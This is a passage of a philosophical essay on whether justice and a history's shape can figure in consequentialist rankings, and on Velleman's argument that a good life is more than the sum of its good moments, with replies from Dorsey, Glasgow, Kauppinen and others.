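In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Verbeek examines this kind of defense. He argues that, as the story stands, the mother either lets something irrelevant to her own values decide her choice or fails to be forward-looking. Redescribing the outcomes solves the problem only if the new description reflects something she cares about. A mother who values fair tosses must also accept the result when Benjamin wins. If she asks for another toss only when he wins, she values Abigail's getting the treat rather than the fairness of the toss.

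### One conquest to prevent five

A consequentialist who includes history in the outcome might count each unjust conquest as a bad event worth −10, in addition to the harm it does. Suppose a ruler learns that she can prevent five such conquests elsewhere, but only by conquering a peaceful neighbour herself. Invading would lead to −10 and not invading would lead to −50, so it seems she ought to invade.

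Nozick calls this kind of theory a "utilitarianism of rights". Its goal is to minimise violations of rights, weighted by their seriousness, instead of maximising happiness. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives the example of punishing somebody known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights. For Nozick, rights are side constraints, which limit the pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. The innocent person is a separate individual with only one life, and nothing others gain from the punishment makes up for what he loses.

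Arneson's *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". This is a good criticism. The separateness of persons may show that we can't trade one person's rights for small gains to others, but it doesn't by itself show that rights never give way. It is reasonable to forbid the ruler to invade even to prevent five conquests, but it is much less clear that she must hold back if invading would prevent five thousand. Nozick himself leaves open whether rights may yield to avert a moral catastrophe.

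Side constraints, even absolute ones, limit what the ruler may do. They don't imply that a history with five conquests is as good as a history with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes something similar on Nozick's behalf when it discusses killing one person to stop a murderer from killing three. It may be less bad, in some sense, if only one dies, but the killing is still forbidden. So a supporter of side constraints can agree that injustice makes a history worse and still tell the ruler not to invade. A consequentialist can't combine these claims so easily, because consequentialism makes the right act depend on the ranking of outcomes.

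The usual reply is to let the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander has no reason to prefer two broken promises to one. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ought to prefer that he keep his and the other two break theirs. By keeping his promise, he does what is best on his own ranking, though not from a neutral point of view.

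This doesn't help if Abe can prevent himself from breaking two promises next week by breaking one today. To rule out breaking today's promise, the ranking must also depend on the time of choice. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes value in such theories as relative to both agents and times. An absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Taken literally, this would have strange effects under uncertainty, since the slightest chance of lying would outweigh any finite benefit.

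Christopher Howard objects that these rankings give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. You shouldn't kill the sixth, seemingly because of what you owe that person, not because you prefer not to be a killer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this preference may itself come from the respect you owe the victim. That is a fair answer to the charge of self-indulgence, but it makes the appeal to preferences look less necessary.

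Relative rankings are also of little use for judging histories. The ruler and the five other conquerors each give special weight to their own invasions, but Masny's god, choosing between two worlds, is none of them. To know which history of humanity would be better, we need a neutral ranking, on which one conquest is better than five equally bad ones.

### When anything can go into the outcome

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, gives a general method for turning a rival theory into a consequentialist one. The consequentialist takes whatever the rival theory treats as relevant to whether acts are right and uses it to rank outcomes instead. For example, to match someone who believes that God requires obedience to the Ten Commandments, a consequentialist can rank any outcome in which the agent obeys them above any in which she doesn't. Portmore argues that the method works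 for every plausible theory.

Consequences can even include events that never happen. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* discusses someone whose preferences depend on whether a woman called Barbara would have shouted at him in a situation that never arose. Including her hypothetical reaction in the consequences makes him a consequentialist again. The case of the mother's coin is similar, since Benjamin's chance of winning matters to her even though he lost.

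If every moral theory has a consequentialist version, calling a theory consequentialist seems to exclude nothing. Nozick dismissed such constructions as gimmicky. James Dreier accepts that the label is empty. In his view, a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar recasts his own non-consequentialist theory in consequentialist form so that he can use decision theory when information is incomplete.

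Portmore thinks two theories that forbid exactly the same acts can still really disagree about why those acts are forbidden. He holds that reasons for acting derive from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. He ranks outcomes by comparing judgments about acts with judgments about preferences and revising both until they fit together, rather than by copying the ranking from a rival theory's list of permitted acts. A parent might think that she ought to hand her daughter over to the police, but also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. On Portmore's method she would have to give up one of these judgments, which someone who copied the rival's verdicts would never have to do.

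The opposite explanation is at least as natural for injustice. W. D. Ross argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. Similarly, the conquest seems to make a history worse because it was unjust. A consequentialist who says so can't define injustice as whatever makes histories worse, so she needs an independent account of which acts are unjust. The entitlement theory would supply one, as would many rival theories.

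Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that not every moral theory can be put in consequentialist form. Some theories, for example, allow prohibition dilemmas, in which all of a person's options are wrong. If an act is wrong only when its outcome ranks below an alternative's, at least one option must be permissible, unless the ranking is circular. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, while others accept circular rankings. Brown's argument limits which theories count as consequentialist, but it doesn't stop a consequentialist from caring about the past.

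The triviality objection applies to the broad family of consequentialist theories, not to any particular ranking. The endpoint-only view ranks histories only by their final state, and the additive view only by the sum of their moments, so neither can break its ties among the four histories by adding fairness, justice or earned success to the outcome as a whole. Arguments that history matters in itself are therefore arguments against these two views, and a consequentialist who accepts Moore's organic unities can agree with those arguments.

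## Velleman on why a good life is more than a sum of good moments

The additive view is easier to test on one person's life than on a history that spans generations. The same person lives through all the good and bad periods, so if one order is better than another, it is clear who benefits. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that a life's value to the person living it can be higher or lower than the total value of its moments.

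People may say that someone is doing well just now, which concerns her momentary well-being, or that she had a good year or a good life. Velleman takes both judgments to be about what is good for her, not about whether her life was admirable or meaningful. On the additive view, the value of her life is the sum of her well-being at every moment. Velleman thinks the sum might equal the value of her life, but ordinarily only by accident. The one exception he allows is a life spent semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, which is worth the sum of its moments because it has almost no story.

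### Two lives with the same total

In his main example, Velleman compares two lives. One person has a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and many setbacks, then finds success in middle age and retires peacefully. The other has a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life matches a moment of equal well-being in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still say the first life is better.

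Velleman does not rest his whole argument on this judgment. Somebody else might prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to one of steady contentment with the same total, or the reverse. He claims only that such preferences are reasonable to consider, whereas the additive view excludes them from the start. This caution makes his argument harder to refute with a counterexample, but also weaker. An additive theorist can reply that a judgment may be reasonable to consider and still be false, as many mathematical conjectures have been. To show that the additive view is wrong, Velleman needs at least one of these preferences to be correct.

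Cahn and Vitrano (2025), in *The Trajectory of a Life*, are less sure that people prefer late success. They compare a scholar who has a stellar reputation for many years with one who struggles until late in life, then receives a prestigious chair and various honours. They also note that nearly all professional athletes become famous early, and ask whether students would turn down such a career for that reason. Probably few would. But Cahn and Vitrano say that early success brings lasting happiness, and if so, the athlete's life contains more happiness in total. Someone could therefore choose it and still agree with Velleman about lives whose totals are equal.

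Velleman thinks that people who prefer the rising life would explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. An additive theorist might suspect that these people never accept that the totals are equal, perhaps because they assume that misery is worse in old age or that adults feel everything more intensely than children do. Velleman doubts this, because few of us believe that the best retirement is better than the best childhood.

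### Whether a childhood can limit a life

Velleman borrows a second argument from the philosopher Connie Rosati. If a life is worth the sum of its moments, each year that passes narrows the range of values the life can still have. Suppose somebody lives for 80 years and each year is worth between −10 and 10. At birth, her life could be worth anything from −800 to 800. After fifteen perfect years it can't fall below −500, and after fifteen terrible ones it can't rise above 500. Velleman says nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography this way, counting the subject as already "fifteen years to the good".

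Velleman allows that a bad childhood can do lasting damage and that people can rightly regret having started a career too late, but he denies that early unhappiness always lowers the value of a life.

This argument is less convincing than the one based on the pair of lives. Hardly anyone's life comes near the limits in the example, so readers of biographies have little reason to notice them. It is also not absurd to think that someone who suffered throughout childhood missed a good that no later success can fully replace. An additive theorist could accept the limits and say that childhood is part of life.

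### Slote's two politicians

Velleman built on "Goods and Lives" (1982) by the philosopher Michael Slote. Slote describes a politician who spends his early career out of power, finally wins office, does much good and dies in office at a decent old age. Another politician reaches the same office while young and also does much good, but then loses power and never gets it back. Slote thinks we naturally regard the first man as more fortunate.

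According to Piper (1986), in *Review of Michael Slote's Goods and Virtues*, Slote claims that how much a good contributes to a life depends partly on when it occurs, and that the goals and successes typical of some periods matter more than those of others. Slote says, for example, that we discount the successes and misfortunes of youth and extreme old age compared with those of maturity, so Fletcher treats his theory as one about the prime of life. But Slote also says that we naturally give more weight to whatever happens late in life. Velleman attacks this last claim, the temporal location account.

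The claim that late goods count for more could mean that a sum of money makes someone better off at sixty than the same sum would have at twenty. An additive theorist can accept this, because the difference is already counted in how well off the person is at each age. The claim could also mean that the same increase in momentary well-being adds more to the value of a life if it comes later. Only the second reading conflicts with the additive view, and Velleman assumes it is the one Slote intends.

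Piper objects that we may care about something that merely tends to come late. According to popular wisdom, mathematicians mature intellectually before thirty and historians after fifty. If we value mature achievement, we should value it at different ages in the two professions. She also imagines a mathematician whose early failures poison his life so that late success can't console him, and an athlete who is content to run a restaurant after retiring young. The mathematician doesn't seem more fortunate, even though his success came later.

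Piper also objects, more ambitiously, that a judgment made from no particular point in time can't favour later goods, because nothing is earlier or later from such a standpoint. This seems mistaken. Whether an event is past or future depends on when we ask, but a person's fiftieth birthday always comes after her thirtieth.

Velleman tests Slote's claim by imagining that one of the politicians knows nothing about his life, including his present age. The man will have ten years of political success, and can choose to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman hides the man's age because people tend to care more about future goods than past ones, so a man in his forties might pick the later decade for that reason alone. Velleman suspects that the man, not knowing his age, would be indifferent, or might even reasonably prefer to succeed while young. He would have a clear preference only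 if we added that the later success would come after a slow climb and the earlier success would come before a sudden decline.

Velleman is only predicting what an imaginary politician would choose, but the prediction is plausible. If it is right, the date of a success does not explain Slote's case. The upward trend might still explain it, as the pattern account holds. Velleman therefore needs cases in which the trend is the same but the value differs.

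### How later events change the meaning of earlier ones

The politician on whom Lucky Rise is modelled toils for years and then wins either an election or the lottery. Winning the election makes his toil a good investment and his success a reward, while winning the lottery makes the toil superfluous and the success a windfall. Velleman concludes that an event contributes to the value of a life through its meaning, that is, its place in the life's story.

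"Meaning" is a vague word for this, but Rosati gives a more precise account in the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good*. One event changes the meaning of another if it affects what we can truthfully judge about the other event and which emotions are appropriate towards it. After the election, the politician can truthfully say that his efforts succeeded, and it makes sense for him to be glad he made them.

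Velleman denies that later success makes years of toil any better to live through. If an ambitious person dies at the height of her career, nobody would say she had been faring steadily worse towards the end just because she kept acquiring ambitions that death would frustrate. Nor would we tell someone who grew up in poverty that his childhood was fine after all because his hopes came true at forty. His later life may compensate for his childhood without improving it. Velleman disagrees here with Dorsey, who thinks later events can change how well off someone was earlier.

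Velleman also discusses the common belief that learning from misfortune is important. If a life's value were just the sum of its moments' value, a lesson from a personal tragedy would be worth no more than an equally good lesson from elsewhere. Someone invited to learn from the tragedy could reply, "No, I think I'll read a book instead," because the book would offset the loss just as well.

Velleman says we value lessons from our own mistakes even when we will never have the chance to repeat the mistake, and that we also want to learn from illnesses and freak accidents. So the special value of these lessons can't come only from helping us avoid mistakes we are likely to repeat. It can't come only from peace of mind either, because forgetting the misfortune might bring as much. Velleman has also already rejected the idea that useful things add value of their own to what they produce. The lesson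 must therefore matter because it gives the misfortune a different place in the person's life. In his terms, a lesson from the tragedy redeems it, whereas one from a book only offsets it.

Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, shows that a good later event does not redeem an earlier one just because the earlier one caused it. In Liu's example, Ayumi moves to Los Angeles to become a songwriter and struggles for years, supporting herself with part-time jobs. At one of them, in a coffee shop, she meets Sergio, and they build a happy relationship around their love of the outdoors. She would not have met him if she had stayed at home, but the relationship doesn't seem to redeem what she gave up for music.

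Ding, by contrast, learns from his failed marriage that he handles conflict badly. He becomes more conciliatory, which wins him a promotion and later helps him succeed in business. On Liu's account, a bad event is redeemed only if something connects it to a good one, such as a lesson about what went wrong, and that lesson or other link either helps bring about the good event or is part of what makes it good. This explains Velleman's example better than his own appeal to stories does, but it is more demanding, because the lesson has to do some good in the person's life.

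Velleman's third example compares two lives that each include ten years of unhappy marriage. In the first, the person divorces and immediately begins a happy second marriage. In the second, the couple stay together and their marriage becomes equally happy. The person regards the ten bad years as a dead loss in the first life and as the foundation of later happiness in the second. Velleman thinks the second life may be better, even though the two lives are equally good day by day.

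An obvious explanation is that the divorced person wanted the first marriage to succeed, but it didn't. To rule this out, Velleman supposes that during those ten years the person also wanted, just as strongly, to start again with somebody else, but never acted on it. Each ending now satisfies one of the old desires and frustrates the other. Velleman still prefers the ending in which the first marriage recovers, because the person had worked to fulfill that desire.

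If Velleman is right, past effort can be a reason to continue with something. An unhappily married person who could be equally happy in the long run with their current partner or a new one would have a pro tanto reason to stay. If the point of staying is to make the earlier effort worthwhile, the person gains something by it, unlike a sick theatregoer who makes the mistake of going out because the ticket has cost money. The reason may be quite weak, though. It would not justify even a few more miserable years unless the good of saving the marriage were large, and Velleman does not say how large it is.

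Rosati accepts that the relations between events can affect how good a life is, but doubts that stories explain why. When a pianist succeeds after years of practice, the practice was worthwhile because she has achieved something valuable. A doctor with a thriving practice has carried out a sensible plan of life. Calling these facts "narrative" seems to add nothing. This is a good objection to Velleman's explanation, and it easily accounts for the politician, who achieves his aim only if he wins the election. It is harder to apply to the tragedy, because people don't plan to suffer tragedies in order to learn from them. The objection doesn't support the additive view either, because whether someone has achieved a long-standing aim also depends on more than one moment.

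Velleman uses the idea of meaning to explain why middle age can seem more important than youth. Almost any childhood could be the start of a good life, so a young person has many ways to go on to live well. By middle age she is continuing a particular story, which may have only a few good continuations, so she has to plan more carefully. Slote may have noticed this extra care and taken it as evidence that the years of middle age themselves count for more.

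### Why no formula gives the value of a life

Velleman calls the value of a life a second-order good, a good that consists in some fact about other goods. Some second-order goods add nothing. If I gain something good, it is also good that I gained it, but this can't be an additional benefit. Otherwise, having gained that benefit would be yet another benefit, and so on, and every gain would be infinitely large.

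A just distribution may be a second-order good that adds value. Some people think a more equal distribution can be better even if the total stays the same. We could work out this value from a list of everyone's shares, though not from the total, so it is only weakly irreducible. Others think justice depends on whether people deserve their shares because of their actions or character. In that case we could not work out the value even from a complete list of shares, so it is strongly irreducible. This is close to Nozick's contrast between principles based only on the structure of a distribution and principles of desert based on past conduct.

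Velleman reads Slote's theory as making the value of a life only weakly irreducible, because that value can be calculated from how well off the person was at each age. John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter hold a similar view. They think that two lives of equal length must be equally good if the two people were equally well off at every age. Velleman disagrees, because later good fortune may have redeemed one person's suffering and not the other's.

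If he is right, no formula of this kind can work, however complicated, for the same reason that no rule about scores and dates could separate Rise from Lucky Rise. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must either deny that the politician's two lives differ in value or say, as Dorsey would, that earning the success makes the last period itself better.

Velleman thinks there may be some turns for the worse that no amount of happiness before or after can offset. He doubts that a life that goes steadily downhill can be good just because it starts high enough. It could be if, for example, a year in one's prime simply counted three times as much as a year of childhood, since 30 points of childhood happiness would then make up for a loss of 10 points in midlife. The possibility of losses that can't be offset would explain why we see some wisdom in the story of Solon, the Athenian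 statesman who refused to call the rich king Croesus happy without knowing how his life would end.

But this conclusion doesn't follow from strong irreducibility. Suppose a life is worth the sum of its moments, plus 10 if the person's main project succeeds. No formula that uses only the amounts and dates of momentary well-being could give the right answer, because it would leave out whether the project succeeded. Yet 10 more points of ordinary happiness would exactly make up for failure. Velleman first says only that some goods of this kind may not be exchangeable for good moments, but he then mistakenly infers from their irreducibility that they "hence cannot be exchanged" for patterns of momentary well-being. Some disgraces may spoil a life beyond repair, but that claim needs its own defence.

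### Momentary and lifetime interests

Rearranging the good and bad periods of a person's life leaves their total unchanged, so it is puzzling how the person could benefit. Velleman answers that the rearrangement brings no additional momentary benefits, but that momentary benefits are not the only kind. He holds that everyone's self-interest has two dimensions, an interest in being well off at particular moments and a separate interest in having a good life.

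Velleman applies this distinction to prudence. He suggests that imprudent people may care too much about momentary goods in general, whereas philosophers usually say that they care too much about goods that are near in time. Someone who carefully balances today's pleasures against next year's could still be imprudent if she never asks what kind of life they will make.

Velleman also applies this view to death. It may be rational for a patient to accept death despite the prospect of a few more good weeks, or to want to live on through nothing but hardship, depending on which would be the better ending to her life. He has since changed his mind about some of this. In the introduction to his collection *Beyond Price*, he writes that he no longer thinks there is a single right way to feel about death, and that love, not self-interest, should guide the choice to die.

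The last part of *Well-Being and Time* explains why the value of a life might not equal the sum of the values of its moments. Two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce separately. Similarly, we can judge how someone is doing financially without asking about her health, but we can't judge how she is doing overall by adding separate scores for her finances and health, because a million dollars may do less for someone who is too ill to enjoy it. Velleman thinks judgments about single moments are limited in the same way, because they ignore how the events of a moment interact with what came before and after.

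This comparison seems to undermine Velleman's claim that there are two separate interests. When a financial judgment conflicts with an overall judgment, we normally follow the overall one. Why not treat momentary well-being the same way, and say that only the life as a whole really matters?

Velleman replies that taking a financial point of view is optional, but living in the present is not. A person is both the subject of each moment and the protagonist of a whole life. What benefits her now is a real benefit, even if it does nothing for her life as a whole. He therefore also rejects the reverse of the additive method, which would start with the value of the life and assign each moment a share. This is a reasonable defence of momentary interests, but he offers no rule for when they conflict with lifetime interests. For example, someone who could spend her last ten years either in idle comfort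 or in painful work that completes her life's project has a reason for each option.

### Who can have a good life

Velleman thinks that some animals have momentary interests only. His example is a cow, and his argument has three premises:

1. A cow can't conceive of itself as existing through time.
2. A creature that can't do so can't care about a sequence of moments or about its life as a whole.
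3. Nothing is good or bad in itself for a creature that lacks the capacity to care about it.

It follows that a cow can have good and bad moments but not a good or bad life. According to Velleman, its moments don't add up to anything, not even to zero. He also concludes that an early death can't harm a cow, because the cow isn't badly off at any moment after it dies, and it had no interest in its life as a whole that death could damage.

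The first premise may well be false. In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley points out that a cow walking to a hill to eat the grass there seems to want something in the future. But his main objection would stand even if the premise were true. Suppose a cow will either suffer constant torture until it dies or live happily and freely. On Velleman's view, each happy moment is better for the cow than a moment of torture, but neither future as a whole is better for it than the other. Bradley thinks, plausibly, that this can't be right.

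Velleman argues that any method of combining a cow's moments would be arbitrary, because nothing in the cow's point of view determines whether two good moments are exactly twice as good as one. His argument may hold when one future has both more pleasure and more pain. But in Bradley's case every moment of one future is better than every moment of the other, so we can rank them without knowing how much two moments are worth together.

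Bradley suggests a narrower version of the third premise. A school class can't care about anything, but its happiness is still good because it consists of the pupils' happiness. Similarly, a cow's life can be good because its moments are good, even if the cow can't care about the total. The capacity to care may be necessary only for value that doesn't come from the parts, such as the value of overcoming a hardship. On this version, cows have lifetime totals but no life stories that are good or bad for them, and death can harm them by reducing the total.

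Fletcher gives an example that challenges even this compromise. One vet gives dogs a painful vaccination and later a painless death, and another gives a painless vaccination and later a painful death. Fletcher thinks an owner has some reason to choose the first vet, although the dog forgets the pain of the vaccination immediately. If this is because the dog's life would be better, then order matters even for a creature that can't think about it. But the owner's preference may come from how we feel about deathbeds, so the example is less persuasive than Bradley's.

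Velleman's condition concerns what a creature is able to care about, whether or not it does. A man who never plans beyond the weekend can still have a better or worse life story, because he could take an interest in it. Infants are a harder case, since they can't yet think of themselves as existing over time. Velleman could perhaps say that they have this capacity in an undeveloped form, because they need only grow up to exercise it, whereas a cow would have to become a different kind of creature. His argument does require a single subject who lives through the whole sequence and has a point of view from which it could matter, and it is not obvious that humanity is such a subject.

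## Rival explanations of the preference for lives that improve

Velleman thinks that people who prefer a rising life are responding to how its later events bear on its earlier ones. Frances Kamm disagrees, and her view is the pattern account applied to one person's life. She thinks that improvement is good for a person even when it redeems nothing, as when somebody leaves a miserable marriage and then happens to win the lottery. The win has no connection to the marriage, but on Kamm's view it is still better for the good luck to follow the misery than to precede it.

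Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example from Larry Temkin. One life has five periods of twenty years, with well-being at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A second life has the same levels in reverse, so both add up to 250. If the second life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and an additive theorist would have to call it the better life. Temkin thinks that adding up well-being leaves out the direction of the two lives, which he counts as one factor among many.

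### Improvement as a good in itself

Joshua Glasgow tries to explain the extra value by arguing that gains in well-being are good in themselves and losses are bad in themselves, in addition to the value of the levels they lead to. If Dora loses someone she loves, it is bad for her that the person is gone and that she is sad for a long time. Glasgow thinks it is also bad for her that she is now so much worse off than she was.

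Glasgow supports this by pointing out that people regret losses and find them depressing. *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, a paper attacking the pattern account, replies that people regret missed gains too. Someone who fails to get her dream job may regret it for years, even though her well-being never fell. A rising life misses out on as much well-being early on as its mirror image loses later, so both contain equal reason for regret. This weakens the evidence from regret but doesn't refute Glasgow, whose claim compares a person with her earlier self, because someone who never had the job is no worse off than she was before.

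Kamm considers eleven possible reasons for preferring an upward slope and keeps six. One is that each moment of a rising life adds more to the total than the moment before, while each moment of a declining life adds less. The same paper objects that when a life declines until forty and then improves, each moment after forty also adds more than the last, though the whole life is shaped like a V. This objection seems right, because Kamm's reason favours improvement from now on, whatever the overall slope.

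A more serious problem is that one can make a life slope upwards by making its beginning worse. Fletcher imagines a prosperous old man who has forgotten the first half of his life and pays an investigator to look into it. The investigator phones with the "good news" that the man's early life was horrible, so his life has improved. Fletcher also imagines parents who leave a nice town for an underwhelming one just to give their child's life a duller start, with no effect on the child's adult years. If an upward shape benefits people, the parents have some reason to move, but Fletcher thinks they have none.

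Glasgow's answer is that the benefit of a slope may always be smaller than the loss of well-being needed to create it. Fletcher finds this ad hoc, because it would be a striking coincidence if two separate values always lined up so neatly. But the arithmetic is less mysterious than he suggests. Let *b* be the bonus for each point gained and the penalty for each point lost, as in the comparison of Rise and Fall. Ups and downs in the middle then cancel out, which leaves

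value of the life = total + *b* × (last period − first period).

If *b* is ½, making the first period one point worse lowers the total by one point and raises the bonus by half a point. As long as *b* is below 1, a worse start never raises the overall score, and this doesn't depend on a coincidence. The bonus can still be large enough to matter. In Temkin's example, the rising life scores 250 + 40 = 290, and the falling life that ends at 12 scores 252 − 39 = 213.

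The formula doesn't fully remove Fletcher's objection, since the parents would still have some reason to move, and it is hard to believe that the dull years would do their child any good. This version of the pattern account is also close to the temporal location account, because the formula is equivalent to giving the first period a weight of 1 − *b*, the last a weight of 1 + *b* and every other period a weight of 1. Fletcher's own view gives the ending extra weight but doesn't discount the beginning, so it gives nobody a reason to make a childhood worse.

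### Cases where order seems not to matter

Dorsey accepts that lives that improve are better in some way. He compares O. J. Simpson, who went from football stardom to a murder trial and later to prison, with an invented mirror image, J. O. Nospmis, who goes to prison at twenty-five and becomes a much-loved basketball coach. Dorsey thinks Nospmis's life has something good in it that Simpson's lacks, even if Simpson never thinks about his past. But he argues that the upward slope is only a sign of this good, which is itself a relation between events, typically the success of a long-term project.

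He supports this with cases in which the slope is present and the projects are not:

- **Two weekends.** In one, a man enjoys a football game on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and is only a little better on Sunday. In the other, the hangover comes first and the game is on Sunday.
- **Two pleasure machines.** Two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. One machine starts at zero and slowly increases the pleasure, and the other does the reverse.
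- **Two wine drinkers.** Two people are equally successful throughout their lives and drink a glass of red wine every week. One enjoys it slightly less each year and the other slightly more.

Dorsey thinks order makes no difference in any of these cases, but anyone who values improvement for its own sake must prefer the second weekend, the first machine and the second drinker.

The weekend case is the weakest of the three. Glasgow accepts that the improving weekend is better, and he thinks very small gains have value too slight to notice. The same reply works for the wine case. If the benefit of a better slope is a fraction of the pleasure in a glass of wine, we shouldn't trust our impression that the benefit is zero.

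The pleasure machines are a better test because the difference there is as large as possible. Glasgow has the opposite intuition about them, and he suspects that the unreality of such lives distorts our judgment. Fletcher's example of children with conditions that will kill them very young avoids this difficulty. These children have no long-term projects, but it still seems better to Fletcher for their short lives to improve than to get worse. Many people will agree, though perhaps because they can't bear to think of a child dying in misery. Fletcher takes the example to show that endings matter. If he is right, the ending should also matter for the people on the machines, which Dorsey denies. I see no further case that would settle this disagreement, and both sides rely on reactions to lives very unlike their own.

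Dorsey also compares two real people. Jack McKeon never played in baseball's major leagues, managed teams for decades with moderate success and won the World Series in his seventies. John Riggins was a football star whose life, Dorsey assumes, peaked at thirty-three, after which he became a sports broadcaster. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just because its best part came late. This is plausible, although the two lives differ in so many ways that a small advantage for McKeon would be easy to miss. The comparison does show that a successful project can come early in life, and a fullback's career would not be better if his best season came at seventy.

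### Merit, growth and desire

Antti Kauppinen gives one of the most detailed accounts of which relations between events matter. He holds that what an event adds to the story of a person's life depends on how far it helps her reach her goals, how valuable those goals are and how far she merits her success through her own efforts and abilities. The politician who wins the election after years of work does well by this standard. If he wins the lottery instead, the money may serve some of his goals, but he has done nothing to merit it.

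Kauppinen uses this account to explain away the appeal of improvement. He compares someone whose life gets better in superficial ways through luck with someone whose life gets worse because a noble effort failed, and he judges the second life better. Glasgow correctly replies that this shows only that merit can outweigh the trend. To show that the trend doesn't matter, Kauppinen would need an improving life and a declining life of equal merit, and a reader who has no preference between them.

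Gil Hersch and Daniel Weltman object that Kauppinen makes too much depend on luck and on happy endings. Suppose two chemists work equally hard and equally well on a vaccine, and a fire destroys the second one's laboratory a week before the decisive trial. On Kauppinen's account, the years of work turn out to have been worth more to the first chemist than to the second. I don't find this very damaging, because luck affects how well people's lives go on every theory. But Kauppinen's standard of merit doesn't remove luck from the value of a life.

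Samuel Clark argues in *Narrative, Self-Realization, and the Shape of a Life* (2018) that if the shape of a life matters, it matters because some shapes are those of people realising themselves, not because of the stories they form. He develops this view partly through the life story of the poet Siegfried Sassoon. His explanation overlaps with Kauppinen's, since developing one's abilities often involves succeeding at something difficult, but it also covers people who grow without reaching any particular goal.

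Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, holds that people are well off when they get what they want, and that a life's shape is good or bad for someone only if she wants or dislikes it. So a rising life could be bad for a person who would hate to peak late. Dorsey objects that Nospmis may never have had any desire about the slope of her life, and her turnaround would still be a good thing about her life. A desire theorist can reasonably answer that Nospmis did want to make up for her early mistakes and to succeed as a coach. These desires explain why her life went well without appeal to its slope. They don't explain why the slope itself would be good, but Dorsey doesn't believe that it is.

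### Adding up moments after all

Dorsey keeps the additive view, on which a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments, by letting relations between events change how good each moment is. Velleman counts those relations only towards the value of the life as a whole. According to Dorsey, the two methods rank lives in the same order, so we can't use our preferences among lives to decide which method is right.

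Brown replies that even if relations affect momentary well-being, the additive view also requires that they affect the value of a life in no other way, and that Dorsey gives no argument for this. Brown also imagines an athlete who wins a great trophy and, a year later, behaves so insufferably at a party that he loses all his friends. It is hard to believe that this made him any worse off at the moment he received the trophy. Yet Dorsey makes a very similar claim about Simpson, that his later disgrace made his early award worth less to him at the time.

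*When the Shape of a Life Matters* (Campbell 2014) defends the idea that a person's well-being at one moment depends on what happens at other times. The size of Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay's achievement in climbing Everest in 1953 depended on nobody's having done it before. A law student who is exhausting herself for a degree is laying the foundations of a career if she will eventually qualify. If she will fail and get nothing from the attempt, she is wasting her time, and Campbell thinks she is already worse off for it. The Everest example is convincing, but it concerns only dependence on the past. I would rather say that the student's failure will make her life as a whole go worse than that it makes her worse off while she is studying.

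Campbell's main concern is the puzzle of when the shape of a life benefits someone, if it does. He separates two things that "shape" could mean. One is the curve of basic goods such as happiness and knowledge. The other is the curve of overall well-being, which includes everything good or bad for the person at each moment, even any benefit she gets from the first curve.

Campbell thinks that the curve of basic goods can be good or bad for someone throughout her life. A happy child whose life will go steadily downhill is already unfortunate in that one respect, though this matters much less than her happiness. If he is right, an additive theorist, who calculates the value of a life by adding up its days, can include the misfortune in the total. But the theorist then has to know how much of it falls on each day, or a long decline will count more than a short one merely because it has more days.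 Campbell says that nobody needs a complete account of this for practical purposes, but the additive theorist needs one for the calculation.

For the curve of overall well-being, Campbell gives the example of Zack, who believes it is very good for a person to have exactly the same curve as Charlie Chaplin. Suppose Chaplin's well-being was 5, then 6, then 7, and having this curve gave him an extra point in the last period. That would raise the 7 to an 8, and he would no longer have the curve that earned him the point. If the 7 already included the point, he had the curve only because of a benefit he received for having it. So this benefit can't arrive at any particular time.

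Velleman could accept that conclusion, since he thinks some things are good for a person's life without being good for her at any moment. Campbell doubts that this makes sense. He imagines that a trusted source sends you a note saying you have suffered a terrible harm that never was, is or will be bad for you at any moment. You might well decide not to worry. But the note is reassuring partly because it doesn't specify the harm. If you learned that you had devoted your life to a worthless cause, you would probably not be comforted to hear that this was bad for you at no particular time.

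Hersch and Weltman offer a more general defence of adding up moments in *A new well-being atomism* (2022). They hold that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments, but they understand momentary well-being broadly enough to include things like completing a project. When a rising life is better, they say, it contains more well-being at various moments. Their view can fit almost any judgment about which of two lives is better, just as a broad enough notion of "outcome" can make almost any moral theory consequentialist. It avoids Velleman's example by redescribing his two lives as having unequal totals.

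### Whether we imagine extra well-being

A sceptic can go further and say that people who prefer the rising life are making a mistake. Fred Feldman, who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure, asks whether the people in the two lives notice how their lives are going. If they do, the one whose life is improving probably enjoys the improvement and the other suffers from the decline, so the improving life contains more pleasure. If they don't notice, Feldman finds it implausible that the shape matters to them. Glasgow points out that this omits the case Velleman has in mind, in which both people notice and care but their totals are still equal.

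Feldman also suggests why we might be misled. A life that improves is pleasant to contemplate, and we may confuse that pleasure with the pleasure of living it. Or we may think that the world is better for containing such a life and conclude that the life is better for the person who lives it. The first suggestion doesn't explain why people who enjoy tragedies don't want to live through the events they depict.

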